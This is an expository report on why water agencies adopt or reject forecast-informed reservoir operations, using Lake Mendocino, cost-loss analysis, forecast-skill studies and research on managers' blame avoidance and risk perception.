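# Why Water Agencies Adopt or Reject Forecast-Driven Decision Support, and What This Implies for AI

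## How a reservoir is run and where a forecast can enter

Water agencies store rain and snowmelt behind dams and decide each day how much to release. Weather and river forecasts could inform that decision, but many dams still run on seasonal rules that ignore them, even though forecasts have improved for decades. The Western States Water Council (2026), a body of western state governments, notes that most manuals for federally regulated dams in the western United States date from a time when forecasts were too unreliable for flood operations. The question of why agencies adopt or reject forecasts is relevant again because AI systems now issue weather forecasts and can recommend a release to the official who decides.

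Lake Mendocino, a reservoir on the East Fork of the Russian River in northern California, is the standard example. In December 2012 an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that brings heavy rain when it reaches the coast, filled the part of the lake meant for storing water. It also pushed about 25,000 acre-feet into the part that must stay empty for floods. (An acre-foot, the US unit of reservoir volume, is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The dam's rules required the operators to release that extra water, and they did so even though no storm was forecast, according to the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Preliminary Viability Assessment of Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (2017). No further large storm came that winter.

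On 16 April 2013 the lake held 62,463 acre-feet, about 10,000 less than in mid-February. The Sonoma County Water Agency projected in its *Description of Temporary Urgency Change Petition Request* (2013) that the lake would fall below 20,000 acre-feet by October unless the state let the agency release less water into the river. The state agreed, but the lake was still down to 28,457 acre-feet on 18 December, according to the agency's *Petition for Temporary Urgency Change* (2013). Nearby Ukiah had received 7.67 inches of rain since 1 January, 22 per cent of the average and the least in 120 years of records.

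Accounts of the release differ on what the operators expected. The Water Education Foundation, a Californian non-profit, says they were making room for a series of approaching storms. The steering committee's version deserves more weight because the committee included officials from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, although the example also suited the committee's purpose of exploring forecast-based operation. Nick Malasavage, a Corps operations chief, has also told the Scripps Institution of Oceanography that under the old rules the Corps had to release water "regardless of the upcoming weather". Whichever account is right, the rule required the release. Galaitsi, Rand and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Stakeholder collaboration in the forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) pilot project* that the operators had no legal flexibility to keep the water, whatever the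 forecast.

### Two pools and a curve

Lake Mendocino holds 116,500 acre-feet when the water reaches the crest of its spillway. Above that level, water flows over the spillway and operators no longer control what leaves the lake. The dam's rules divide this capacity into a lower water supply pool, which stores water for users, and an upper flood pool, which operators must keep empty except during and just after a flood. The boundary between the pools changes with the date, and its level over the year is called the rule curve, or guide curve.

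In winter the curve allows 68,400 acre-feet of storage, which leaves 48,100 empty for floods. The 25,000 acre-feet of December 2012 took up about half of that space. In summer the curve allows 111,000 acre-feet, which leaves 5,500 empty. The winter limit applies from 1 November to 1 March, according to CW3E, the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes at Scripps, and the full summer limit begins on 10 May.

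The engineers who drew the curve in the 1950s knew the historical pattern of wet winters and dry summers but had no useful forecasts. As far as they could tell, a big storm could arrive on any winter day, so the flood space had to stay empty all winter. The Press Democrat's *Feds OK extra storage at rising Lake Mendocino* gives an example of the danger, quoting a Corps official who recalled that a storm in February 2006 raised the lake to around 114,000 acre-feet, within about 2,500 of the spillway crest.

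Keeping the lake low reduces the water supply. About 93 per cent of the year's rain falls between October and May, largely in the months when the curve requires a low lake, so refilling it for summer depends on late storms. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) compared two successive years with nearly the same total rainfall and found that the lake held very different amounts of water because the rain fell at different times relative to the curve. Refilling has also become harder since 2006, because a hydroelectric project has sent 56 per cent less water into the lake from the neighbouring Eel River, with the largest reductions in late winter and spring.

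The same reservoir space cannot store water for a drought and stay empty for a flood on the same day. Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) aims only to let that space hold water while no storm is near and to empty it before one arrives. Nobody in December 2012 could have known that 2013 would be the driest year on record, but operators would have needed only a forecast of the next several days, updated each morning, and permission to keep the water until a storm appeared in the forecast.

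### Who decides

The Corps sets the lake's releases when the water is above the rule curve, in the flood pool, and the Sonoma County Water Agency, now called Sonoma Water, sets them when the water is below it, in the supply pool. The Corps follows its water control manual, the official document that contains the rule curve and binds the operator. The National Weather Service's California-Nevada River Forecast Center predicts the inflow but does not set releases. Arrangements vary from dam to dam. The federal Bureau of Reclamation runs Folsom Dam, above Sacramento, under a flood manual that the Corps revised, as DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported in 2019.

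The water supplier also answers to regulators. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Order Approving Temporary Urgency Change* (2013) cut the flow that the agency had to maintain in the upper Russian River from 185 to 75 cubic feet per second. The agency had to request the cut because a second fixed rule did not reflect conditions at Lake Mendocino. The state based the required flow on how much water entered Lake Pillsbury, a reservoir on another river, the Eel, and by that index 2013 counted as a "Normal" year even as Lake Mendocino drained. The agency could not make up the shortfall from Lake Sonoma, the other large reservoir in the basin, because federal protections for young salmon limited the flow in the creek below it.

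Under this division of authority, the supplier gains when the lake keeps extra water, while the Corps must answer for a flood. Galaitsi and colleagues likewise observe that some partners in the later Lake Mendocino trials took on more risk than others, and that the Corps took on a great deal. A forecast can therefore be good enough for the supplier but not for the flood operator, without either being mistaken.

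### Forecasts of days and forecasts of seasons

A deterministic forecast gives a single predicted value or series, with no stated probability. The River Forecast Center issues one for the lake's inflow over the next five days. A forecaster picks and adjusts a weather model, and the predicted rain drives a model of the catchment. An ensemble forecast gives a set of equally plausible predictions whose spread expresses the uncertainty. The center produces one out to 15 days by running the same catchment model from the same starting conditions with many different weather sequences. An operator who holds water based on a deterministic forecast relies on that one prediction being right. With an ensemble, the operator can count how many of the predictions end with the lake too high, and release water when the count passes a limit.

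Lead time is how far ahead of an event a forecaster issues the forecast, and skill is how much better the forecast is than a simple baseline such as the historical average. Skill shrinks as lead time grows. As it does, the members of the center's ensembles move closer to the historical record, and they match it where skill reaches zero.

Jasperse and colleagues compared several years of the center's wet-season forecasts with what happened. The forecasts accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in daily inflow to the lake one day ahead and 53 per cent five days ahead. For daily rainfall, the figures were 83 and 39 per cent. These figures mostly reflect quiet weather, because most days in the sample were dry. For events that occur once every two years or less often, the three-day and five-day forecasts tended to be too low. One to three days before a flood at Guerneville in December 2014,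 predictions of the river's height ranged from about 4 feet below flood stage to 6 feet above it. The river crested about 2 feet above flood stage.

Forecasts of dry weather do much better, with a hit rate of 0.97 for days without significant rain. But a high hit rate is easy to achieve where most days are dry, so it doesn't by itself show that an operator can safely keep water when the forecast is dry. The serious error is a storm that the forecast misses. Measuring how often this happens requires many storms, and the center's archive of real forecasts was too short to contain enough of them. The center therefore produced hindcasts, which are forecasts made later for past dates using only the information available then, for every day from 1985 to 2017.

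Seasonal and short-term forecasts inform different decisions. Loney and Woolridge (2024), in *Updates to Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) at Folsom and Klamath Dams*, tie short-term weather forecasts to dam safety and seasonal ones to water supply, and they confine FIRO to the short term. The supplier also treated the two differently in its 2013 planning. Its engineers projected the lake's October level by rerunning the weather of 1988, a year with a similar rainfall pattern, and used no seasonal forecast. For the level at the end of December, they relied on a 16-day National Weather Service forecast that showed no significant rain. A survey in which water managers dismiss seasonal outlooks is therefore weak evidence about how the same managers would treat a short-term storm forecast.

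### How much warning a dam needs

If operators keep extra water in the flood pool, they must be able to get rid of it before the next storm. Letting water out ahead of a storm is called pre-release, and two physical quantities set the lead time it needs:

lead time needed = (volume to release ÷ safe release rate) + travel time past the places that flood

The travel time matters because the river also collects runoff below the dam. The catchments of Lake Mendocino and Lake Sonoma together make up only 15 per cent of the area that drains to Guerneville. Water released too late would still be in the channel when the storm's runoff arrived, and would add to the flood the release was meant to reduce.

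Releasing 10,000 acre-feet from Lake Mendocino without causing damage downstream takes about two days, at roughly 2,500 cubic feet per second. The water then travels 74 miles to Guerneville, moving faster when the river is fuller. The travel times in the 1986 manual add up to 62 hours at a flow of 1,000 cubic feet per second and 26 hours at 40,000. Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, therefore add one to three days of travel to the two days of release, for a total lead time of three to five days. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee had more cautiously allowed two to three days for travel and asked for forecast skill at five days.

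The steering committee wrote that a flexible rule could have saved up to 25,000 acre-feet in December 2012. But releasing that much water at the safe rate takes about five days, plus two for travel, so operators would have needed a week's warning to empty the flood pool again, which is more than a five-day forecast gives them. The rule the Corps eventually adopted lets operators keep at most 11,650 acre-feet above the old curve, a little under half of what they released in 2012.

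How much a forecast helps depends on the dam and the region. Folsom Dam's original outlets could not release water fast enough, so its manual had to provide for as much as 670,000 acre-feet of flood space. Forecasts could not be of much use there until the dam had a new spillway, which the US Army Corps of Engineers Sacramento District expected to allow earlier releases based on forecasts. Talbot and Yeates map the skill of rainfall forecasts one to three days ahead and find it highest in the West, where atmospheric rivers and mountains govern the rain, and lower in the central and southeastern states, where thunderstorms and tropical systems do.

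### Four degrees of adoption

"Using a forecast" can mean almost anything from glancing at it to obeying it. Turner, Xu and Voisin (2020), in *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States*, observe that forecasts often guide releases but that data on how and when operators apply them are lacking. Four degrees help to keep the evidence straight:

- *Looked at.* Operators see the forecast, and the release is the same as it would have been without it. December 2012 belongs here.
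- *Informal influence.* The forecast sways an operator's judgement within whatever latitude the rules leave, and no document mentions it. Jasperse and colleagues report that operators have long hedged their releases in this way, where deterministic forecasts had proved reliable.
- *Permitted.* A written rule allows operators to act on a forecast and leaves the choice to them. Lake Mendocino's manual has done this since October 2025. The July 2025 notice of the draft, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, describes the extra storage as discretionary and keeps full control with the Corps.
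- *Required.* A written rule turns the forecast into an obligation. Folsom's 2019 manual comes closest. In the slides of the *Folsom Joint Federal Project Forecast Operations Study*, the forecast inflow over the next one to five days fixes the top of the water supply pool, though operators still weigh "confidence and risk" when they decide how far to raise a release.

Informal use of forecasts seems to be common, but few US manuals provide for more than that. The reason can't be inferred from the December 2012 release, because the manual required that release whatever other motives the operators had. There are five possible explanations. Forecasts may miss too many storms or come too late to improve on the fixed rule. Officials may keep to routine because they are less exposed to blame for a bad outcome if they followed standard practice. The operating rules may forbid acting on a forecast.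 Agencies may fear that a court will hold them liable for a flood that follows a forecast-based decision. Or operators may rely only on tools they have come to trust, and may not yet trust a new forecast, however accurate it is.

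## The case that forecasts are often not worth acting on

Some operators may ignore forecasts because acting on them would do more harm than good. If so, rejecting forecasts is a sound decision, and we don't need blame, law or trust to explain it. The argument depends on a simple calculation whose inputs differ greatly from dam to dam.

### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it prevents if a bad event happens, and *p* the probability of that event. Taking the precaution costs *C* and saves *p* × *L* on average, so it pays when

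p > C ÷ L

Suppose that a pre-release costs $2 million in water and prevents $20 million of flood damage if the storm arrives. Acting then pays when the chance of the storm is above 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, the release saves $6 million on average. At 5 per cent it saves only $1 million, half of what it costs. (If the storm refills the lake, the water is wasted only when the storm misses, and the threshold falls slightly, to 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 per cent.)

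A forecast has value only if it changes what the operator does. Without one, the operator knows only how often storms come, and the best policy is either always to take the precaution or never to take it. Take 100 occasions when a damaging storm is possible, and suppose that it arrives on five of them:

| Operator's policy | Pre-releases | Storms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pre-release | 0 | 5 | $100 million |
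| Always pre-release | 100 | 0 | $200 million |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 5 | 0 | $10 million |
| Follow a forecast with 4 hits and 16 false alarms | 20 | 1 | $60 million |
| Follow a forecast with 4 hits and 36 false alarms | 40 | 1 | $100 million |

Both imperfect forecasts catch four out of five storms. The first saves $40 million, but the second saves nothing because only one in ten of its alarms is right, which is exactly the break-even point for acting on them. With any more false alarms, the operator would do better to ignore the forecast.

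Poor calibration can also remove the gain. A forecast is well calibrated if the events it gives a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time. If storms follow only 5 per cent of those forecasts, an operator who trusts them will pre-release every time and lose $1 million on average. Scheuerer (2017), who presented an experimental rainfall forecast for California, warned that probabilities taken directly from an ensemble are often unreliable because the models are biased and don't represent the full uncertainty. Forecasters can correct this with records of past forecasts and outcomes, but they have few such records for the largest storms. Smaller errors matter less, since an operator who acts when the true chance is 8 per cent loses only $0.4 million on average.

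In a large reservoir the precaution may prevent very little damage. If the lake has enough empty space to hold most of the storm's runoff, the pre-release might avert $4 million of damage instead of $20 million, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If it averts less than $2 million, it isn't worth doing even when the storm is certain. Droughts are similar, since a reservoir that holds several years' supply can meet this year's demand whatever the seasonal outlook.

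At Lake Mendocino, the old rule curve already made operators take the precaution of emptying the flood pool after every storm, so a forecast could help only by showing when it was safe to keep the water. If the water is worth $2 million and a flood made worse by keeping it would cost $2 billion, the operator should keep it only when the chance of such a flood is below 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dry forecasts fail less often than that, forecasters would need about 3,000 independent dry forecasts without one missed storm. Because successive winter days share the same weather, even decades of hindcasts contain far fewer independent cases than days. A flood operator can therefore agree that the forecasts are good but still lack proof that they are reliable enough to justify keeping the water.

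That reasoning assumes the decision is final, but it usually isn't. An operator who keeps water today gets a new forecast tomorrow and can release the water then. The risk that matters is a dangerous storm that comes with less warning than the dam needs to release the extra water, and the operator can reduce that risk by keeping less.

### Why a more skilful forecast may not be more useful

*The value of seasonal climate forecasts* (Watkins and Wei, 2008) applied this kind of economic argument to forecasts of whole seasons. These forecasts often showed significant skill, yet water agencies were slow to adopt them. The usual explanations were that managers misunderstood probabilities, had no easy way to revise their policies, or lacked the will to change. Watkins and Wei proposed instead that at many sites the forecasts were not reliable enough to justify a change. In their model, a forecast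 needed "a surprisingly high level of skill" before it improved much on rules based on the historical climate. That result covers only seasonal forecasts, but they also made a more general point that applies to storm forecasts, which is that the usual measures of skill may be the wrong ones for water managers.

The Corps compares dams using the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. A miss and a false alarm therefore count equally, although in the example above a miss costs $20 million and a false alarm $2 million. If one forecaster catches five of ten storms with no false alarms, and another catches eight with six false alarms, both score 0.5. But an operator who follows the first pays $110 million in total, while one who follows the second pays $68 million.

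Hydrologists have long known that better forecasts don't always improve water management. In *Valuing year-to-go hydrologic forecast improvements for a peaking hydropower system*, Rheinheimer, Bales and colleagues (2016) say that researchers often assume better prediction will lead to better management, and they trace criticism of this assumption back to 1977. In some reservoirs, the forecast doesn't change how much water the operator should release, because the main task is to deliver a fixed amount and the reservoir already holds enough.

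*Forecast-based operation of repurposed small reservoirs for floods, farms, and (low) flows* (Ho, Lang and Ehret, 2026) tested how much is lost when operators have real forecasts instead of perfect knowledge. The study simulated 30 reservoirs in Baden-Württemberg, each smaller than 5 million cubic metres (about 4,000 acre-feet). Operators now use them mainly to catch floods, and the researchers examined whether they could also store water for irrigation or for rivers running low. They recreated the 24-hour forecasts that the state's flood centre could have issued every hour from 2010 to 2021. For each reservoir, they tried 1,000 combinations of three settings: how much inflow triggers storage, how high a forecast triggers a pre-release, and how fast the water is then released. They rejected any combination that made flooding worse.

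Most reservoirs remained useful. Compared with an operator who knew exactly when each flood would begin, the median loss of benefit was 13 per cent for river flows and zero for irrigation. But some reservoirs lost their benefit entirely, and the standard accuracy scores did not show which ones. The four reservoirs whose results changed most had high forecast scores. How often and when floods or flood warnings forced the operator to empty the reservoir mattered more than forecast accuracy. A single false alarm could lead the operator to drain the stored water just before demand rose, and the reservoir might not refill in time. Ho and colleagues conclude that an agency should simulate its own reservoir instead of judging its prospects from forecast accuracy.

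The study probably makes forecasts look somewhat better than they would be in practice. The researchers chose the best settings for each reservoir using the same years on which they measured its performance, which an operator can't do in advance. Nine of the reservoirs also had no flood during the study period, so keeping water in them carried no penalty. But neither these results nor those of Anghileri and colleagues (2016) support a general rejection of forecasts. In Anghileri and colleagues' experiments, based on Lake Oroville, a large reservoir in northern California, streamflow forecasts provided on average 65 per cent of the value of perfect ones.

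### Operators who use forecasts and discount them

Agencies can also use an uncertain forecast cautiously, and there is evidence that Californian operators do. *Uncertainty in Seasonal Runoff Forecasts Affects Water Management Decisions*, by Stillinger, Costello and colleagues, covers rivers that flow from the western Sierra Nevada, where melting snow fills the reservoirs in spring. It compares the water released from April to July with the runoff forecast for those months, the forecast's stated uncertainty, and the space left in the reservoirs. The data are 416 observations, each covering one river basin in one year.

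When the stated uncertainty rose by 10 units, releases fell by about 6 units, even if the central forecast stayed the same. The operators seem to have held water back in case less snowmelt arrived than predicted. This is reasonable if running short in late summer does more harm than having water left over. The reduction was smaller when the forecast runoff was large. The published version, *Reservoir Operators React to Uncertainty in Snowmelt Runoff Forecasts*, covers 14 basins from 1985 to 2018. Its evidence for the link between uncertainty and releases is strong (p = 0.001), but its evidence that a large forecast weakens the link is less firm (p = 0.033).

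The study doesn't record what any operator read or thought. Releases would follow the forecast to some extent even if nobody looked at it, because both depend on the amount of snow. The response to uncertainty is harder to explain this way, although something else about uncertain years could have lowered releases. If the researchers' reading is right, these agencies used seasonal forecasts but gave less weight to the less certain ones, as the cost-loss rule would suggest. Stillinger and colleagues infer that more certain forecasts could lead operators to release more water without anyone having to persuade them.

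### Where in the United States forecasts are good enough

Rainfall forecasts are better in the West than in the central and southeastern states, so ignoring them can be right at one dam and wrong at another. The map by Talbot and Yeates also shows fairly high forecast skill in New England and the Mid-Atlantic, where atmospheric rivers and the coastal storms called nor'easters bring much of the heavy rain.

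*A Summary of U.S. Watershed Precipitation Forecast Skill*, by Cordeira and colleagues, examines rarer storms, the wettest 1 per cent of wet days in each watershed. Forecast skill was again highest on average in California, Oregon and Washington. It was about as high in New England and the Mid-Atlantic at short lead times, but fell faster there as lead time grew. In those regions, a forecast may be useful for a dam that can empty its extra space in a day but not for one that needs four days.

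The Corps has begun to turn such maps into decisions about individual dams. *National FIRO Screening Process* (Yeates, Shearer and colleagues, 2026) reports a first check of 593 dams. The check ruled out 184 of them, or 31 per cent, because the dam had no controlled outlet, because forecasts were not skilful enough, or both. A dam failed on skill only if it scored poorly on the critical success index and its own water manager judged the inflow forecasts insufficient. Another 299 dams faced significant barriers, which included legal and technical obstacles, disagreements among the parties and unclear forecast skill. The remaining 110 had only standard barriers. Poor forecasts are therefore a definite obstacle at no more than 184 dams, and a possible one at some of the 299.

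Good rainfall forecasts don't guarantee good inflow forecasts, because the share of rain that reaches the lake depends on the soil, snow and terrain. *Weather and Watershed Forecasting Make for Dam Smart Water Use* (Eos, 2023), by Eric Shearer of the Corps and Christine Albano of the Desert Research Institute, describes a comparison of runoff at 42 reservoirs in four western states over 40 years. Atmospheric rivers of the same strength produced fairly consistent runoff in small, low basins in southern California and more variable runoff in higher basins of the Sierra Nevada. Runoff was also consistent in some of the highest basins, where most storms bring snow.

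In *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) note that rainfall forecasts are typically weakest for the events in which operators have the most room to reduce flooding. They also warn that forecast errors can lead to worse outcomes than using no forecast. Savannah Lacy, who heads a Corps water management unit in Florida, accepts that forecasts will sometimes be wrong or come too late, but told Eos that "it just doesn't make sense to ignore the information that you have available." The cost-loss rule supports Lacy as long as operators are free to give a weak forecast little weight, but it supports the sceptics where a written rule would make operators act on every alarm.

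### The evidence that forecasts pay

The largest estimate of the potential value of forecasts comes from California. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026), operating 20 of the state's largest reservoirs with forecasts would yield about 315,000 acre-feet of extra water a year, rising to nearly 500,000 in wet years. The economist Tom Corringham and colleagues, who published the underlying paper in *Environmental Research: Water* in August 2026, value the 315,000 acre-feet at between $100 million and $200 million. They also examined a more optimistic case, worth nearly $460 million a year, in which forecasts free 5 per cent of the reservoirs' total capacity, but this could require better forecasts and new construction at some dams.

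These estimates of potential gains don't show that the gains would exceed the costs at any particular dam. The researchers recommend studying each reservoir's feasibility, implementation costs and environmental effects. The main estimate amounts to about 1.6 per cent of the 20 reservoirs' capacity, and the gains are largest in wet years, when water is least scarce. However, the figure leaves out benefits such as hydropower and flood protection, so Corringham calls it conservative. The Corps and California's water department, which both take part in the forecast programme, helped pay for the study.

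In the programme's own accounts, Talbot and Yeates value the extra water from its pilot dams, including Lake Mendocino, at $124.8 million between 2020 and 2026, against $93.4 million spent on research. They calculate the water's value by assigning about $500 to each household it could supply for a year, so the total depends heavily on that price.

In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) modelled 14 Californian reservoirs with actual ensemble forecasts from 2013 to 2023. The simulated operators released water when too many of the predictions showed the reservoir overfilling, and accepted more risk for days further ahead. Average storage rose by 8.1 per cent of capacity, and very large releases became less common. Most of the benefit came in a few years, so an agency could run such a system for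 several winters and see little return.

Two features of that study support the sceptics' case. Rules designed using years without large floods fitted those years too closely to be safe in others. The study also compared its forecast-based rules with a model that ignored forecasts completely, although the researchers acknowledge that experienced operators already use forecasts informally. Where operators do so, a formal rule would add less than it did in the simulation.

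Members of the same group then tested how well different rules cope with forecast errors at Lake Oroville, as described in CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026). They took four historical floods and scaled them up to sizes expected once in 100, 200 or 300 years. For each flood they generated 100 artificial ensemble forecasts with the same kinds of error as the real ones. They then measured how much space the operator would have had to keep empty to manage the flood safely under three rules:

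- An operator counts the predictions that would overfill the lake, as in the study of 14 reservoirs.
- A computer recalculates the best releases every day over the coming forecast period.
- An operator responds only to the total inflow forecast for the next one to five days, using a fairly cautious value from the ensemble.

For floods smaller than the 300-year event, nearly all the rules needed much less empty space than Oroville keeps now. The daily recalculation performed very well with the original forecasts, but its results varied widely across the artificial forecasts. The simple five-day rule was less sensitive to forecast error but gained less. In many cases, the choice of rule mattered less than how much weight the researchers gave to avoiding floods. An agency that distrusts forecasts could therefore choose a cautious rule and accept a smaller gain.

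False alarms would also have done little harm at Oroville. In each year of the forecast record, from 1990 to 2019, far more water flowed into the lake after a pre-release than the operator would have let out, so the lake could have refilled even if the forecast had been too high. This lowers *C* in the cost-loss rule and makes it worthwhile to act on a less certain forecast. A small German reservoir emptied just before a dry spell would not have this inflow to refill it, and CW3E notes that reservoirs with less dependable inflow late in the season may also be at greater risk of not refilling.

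### What would refute this explanation

If forecasts go unused because they have too little value, we would expect operators to act on them where alarms are right often enough and the dam can release water in time, and to ignore them elsewhere. This explanation would fail if researchers found a group of dams where operators did not act on well-calibrated forecasts, even though the operating manual allowed it and the forecasts beat the fixed rule in years not used to design the method.

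Nobody has yet run that test on a large group of dams, but some results already count against the idea that forecasts generally go unused because they have little value. In the Corps' more detailed assessment of 65 sites, Yeates and colleagues place 27 of the Sacramento District's 32 sites in the highest category, for which the advice is to "strongly consider" forecast-based operation or continue with it. This advice doesn't prove that forecasts would improve operations, and most manuals would not let operators act on a forecast anyway. A survey of managers is harder to reconcile with the low-value explanation, because it found that how reliable they thought forecasts were did not predict whether they used them.

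## The case that blame and routine decide

Managers who ignore forecasts usually say the forecasts are unreliable, but the survey above casts doubt on this. A rival explanation is that managers keep to established practice because a failure under a new method would hurt them far more than a failure under the old one. If so, a manager could reject a forecast that would benefit the public and still judge their own interests correctly.

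### What managers said about forecasts

The main evidence comes from *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005), a study of why American water managers made so little use of seasonal climate forecasts. Scientists had become much better at predicting El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world. They expected water managers to be early and eager users of the new forecasts, but by the late 1990s it was clear that few were.

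The team conducted more than 120 interviews in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area. Most of the interviewees worked for government agencies, water and wastewater companies, or emergency services. According to the project's longer report to its federal funder, *Weather Forecasts Are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and colleagues, 2003), each interview lasted at least 90 minutes, and two researchers usually conducted it. The team began with people who used forecasts or might use them, then asked each one to suggest others. This is a good way to trace how information moves between agencies, but because the sample was not random, it can't show how common any view was among water managers as a whole.

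Managers most often gave unreliability as their reason. Yet only one interviewee had direct knowledge of how well the forecasts had performed, and another relied on a meteorologist's remark. Several wanted at least 90 per cent confidence but had trouble justifying that figure or even saying what it meant. Some mocked weather forecasts in general, and one thought that children in Bakersfield did as well as the National Weather Service. But most managers routinely used forecasts of less than three days and described them as highly reliable.

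Managers also tended to think that seasonal forecasts would be useful to somebody else. Water suppliers recommended them to hydropower companies, hydropower companies to emergency managers, and emergency managers to farmers who irrigate. Those farmers already used their own seasonal forecasts and wanted a record of at least five years showing that the new ones were better.

### The wish to stay unnoticed

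Managers in all three regions put reliability first, quality a close second, and cost a distant third. Reliability meant that water always came out of the tap or, for managers who dealt with floods, that even the worst flood caused no substantial loss of life or property. Managers sought to keep costs low once reliability and quality were secure. The main expected benefit of seasonal forecasts was more efficient use of existing dams and pipes, so managers who used them might endanger reliability, their top priority, mainly to lower costs.

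Rayner and colleagues conclude that water agencies measure success by how little attention they attract. When the team asked managers how they knew they were doing a good job, they typically said that customers weren't "storming the building" or that the governor hadn't called. One utility had the legal right to return the solids from its treatment plant to the river, but waited until the river was high enough that nobody would notice.

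Agencies also relied heavily on local experience, which the researchers call craft skill. New staff could need three to ten years to learn a system, and they learned it from older colleagues who passed on the agency's way of working, vetted new techniques and shelved the ones that didn't feel right. Relying on experience can protect an agency from mistakes. When one interviewee downloaded some streamflow data, a long-serving colleague noticed that the creek never ran that high in July; someone had entered the numbers incorrectly. But relying on experience can also exclude useful information. At one urban water district, a group of modellers wanted to add climate forecasts to its models, but the managers didn't find the models credible and preferred reports of current conditions.

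When the team asked what a significant change would have to achieve, the answer was nearly always that it must not make results worse, even in the short run. For example, a utility could not adopt a treatment process that would eventually improve its water if customers would notice a worse taste in the meantime.

### The blame table

Rayner and colleagues summarise these incentives in a table of four outcomes, which they inferred from what interviewees described. The version below adds invented numbers for the blame that falls on the manager, which includes criticism, lost standing or a lost job, but excludes any costs a court might impose.

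| Method | If things go well | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Established procedure | Nobody notices (0) | Some criticism, soon forgotten (1) |
| New method | Nobody notices or sees why it was needed (0) | Prominent failure that can end careers (20) |

Suppose that the established procedure fails on 10 per cent of the occasions that test it. The manager's expected blame is then 10 per cent of 1, or 0.1 units per occasion. Under the new method, each failure costs 20 units, so expected blame falls below 0.1 only if the method fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time. In general, switching pays the manager personally when

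new failure rate < old failure rate × (blame under old method ÷ blame under new method)

If failures do equal harm under either method, the public gains from any new method that fails less than 10 per cent of the time. A method that failed 2 per cent of the time would prevent four out of five failures but raise the manager's expected blame from 0.1 to 0.4. Proving such a low failure rate would also take hundreds of independent trials, as with dry forecasts at Lake Mendocino. The cost-loss rule compares the costs and losses of everyone affected, whereas the blame calculation includes only the consequences for the manager.

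This result depends mostly on the ratio of 20 to 1, which nobody has measured. But the calculation shows that a manager's mind could change without any improvement in the forecast, for example if a respected body endorsed the new method. Managers told the team that other agencies often adopt techniques once the Corps has tested and certified them, because its approval protects anyone who later has to justify a decision. If approval cut the blame for a failure from 20 units to 2, the new method would need to fail less than 5 per cent of the time, rather than less than 0.5 per cent. Corps staff said that bringing an innovation into current practice takes 10 to 15 years.

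Giving managers credit for success would also help. In the table, a new method that works earns the manager no credit. If each success earned one unit of credit, the acceptable failure rate would rise to about 5 per cent, even if the blame for failure stayed the same. For this reason, Rayner and colleagues recommend rewarding managers for innovation.

### When blame favours acting on a forecast

Blame can also push managers away from the established procedure. Before the El Niño winter of 1997, scientists publicly warned of severe storms in California. Emergency managers told the team that they would need proof of a forecast's accuracy before taking emergency measures. Yet that year they had sandbagged buildings and plugged holes in manhole covers because the public was worried. In terms of the table, a public warning raises the blame for doing nothing. If a failure to prepare brings 40 units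 of blame and a failed new method still brings 20, switching lowers the manager's expected blame as long as the new method fails less than twice as often as the old one.

According to the 2003 report, the warning also spread the blame for preparing unnecessarily. Agencies could say that politicians had ordered the work, and politicians could say that scientists had warned them. The scientists had little influence over what the agencies did. Some agencies used the opportunity to do things they had wanted to do for years. One city's emergency planner used the forecast to justify buying an automatic sandbagging machine, which the city had not used again by the time of the interview.

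These preparations don't prove that blame was decisive. Sandbags are cheap compared with flood damage, so acting on a 50 per cent chance of a severe storm can be sensible under the cost-loss rule too. The managers said they were responding to public concern, which favours the blame explanation, but they said so afterwards. A construction manager at a Californian utility gave a clearer example. The rules required expensive erosion protection whenever a storm was forecast, but nobody held the manager responsible for damage from a storm that forecasters had missed. The manager would therefore have been happier with less skilful forecasts, a preference that low forecast value can't explain.

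Agencies also feared looking out of date. Rayner and colleagues found that when one utility bought digital mapping software, its neighbours felt they needed it too. They also found that an agency with outdated technology expected harsh criticism if something went wrong. An old method may therefore stop protecting an agency from blame once enough other agencies have abandoned it.

Outsiders can also force a change. In the Pacific Northwest, fish scientists representing Native American interests pushed to include climate forecasts in the Columbia River streamflow models. The Corps reran its model with the forecasts and revised its position on water levels for the spawning season. The incentives in the table did not apply to the scientists because they had little power over the river and much to gain from a new method.

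### Managers who feel at risk

The survey in *Feeling at risk matters*, by O'Connor, Dow and colleagues (2005), covered managers of community water systems, which supply drinking water to the public, in South Carolina and the Pennsylvania part of the Susquehanna River basin. *Why Don't Community Water System Managers Use Weather and Climate Forecasts?*, by Yarnal, O'Connor and colleagues, reports valid questionnaires from 405 of the 784 systems contacted in Pennsylvania and 269 of the 527 in South Carolina, for a total of 674 and a response rate of 51 per cent. The researchers combined related answers into measures such as trust in forecasts and tested which measures predicted forecast use.

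Managers who found forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who found them unreliable. The strongest predictor of use was whether a manager expected weather to cause problems in the next decade. Those who did were much more likely to use forecasts, whatever kind of weather worried them. Managers of larger systems, and of systems that draw on rivers and lakes, were also more likely to use forecasts, but only for some purposes.

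Managers' expectations depended closely on their experiences in the previous five years. Those who had been through a flood emergency, for example, tended to expect problems in the future. Dow, O'Connor and colleagues (2007) found a similar link between managers' experience of past droughts and how severe they expected the next one to be. *Risk Perceptions of Natural Hazards* reports that managers in the same two regions had faced more drought emergencies than flood emergencies, and that most expected no flood emergency in the next ten years.

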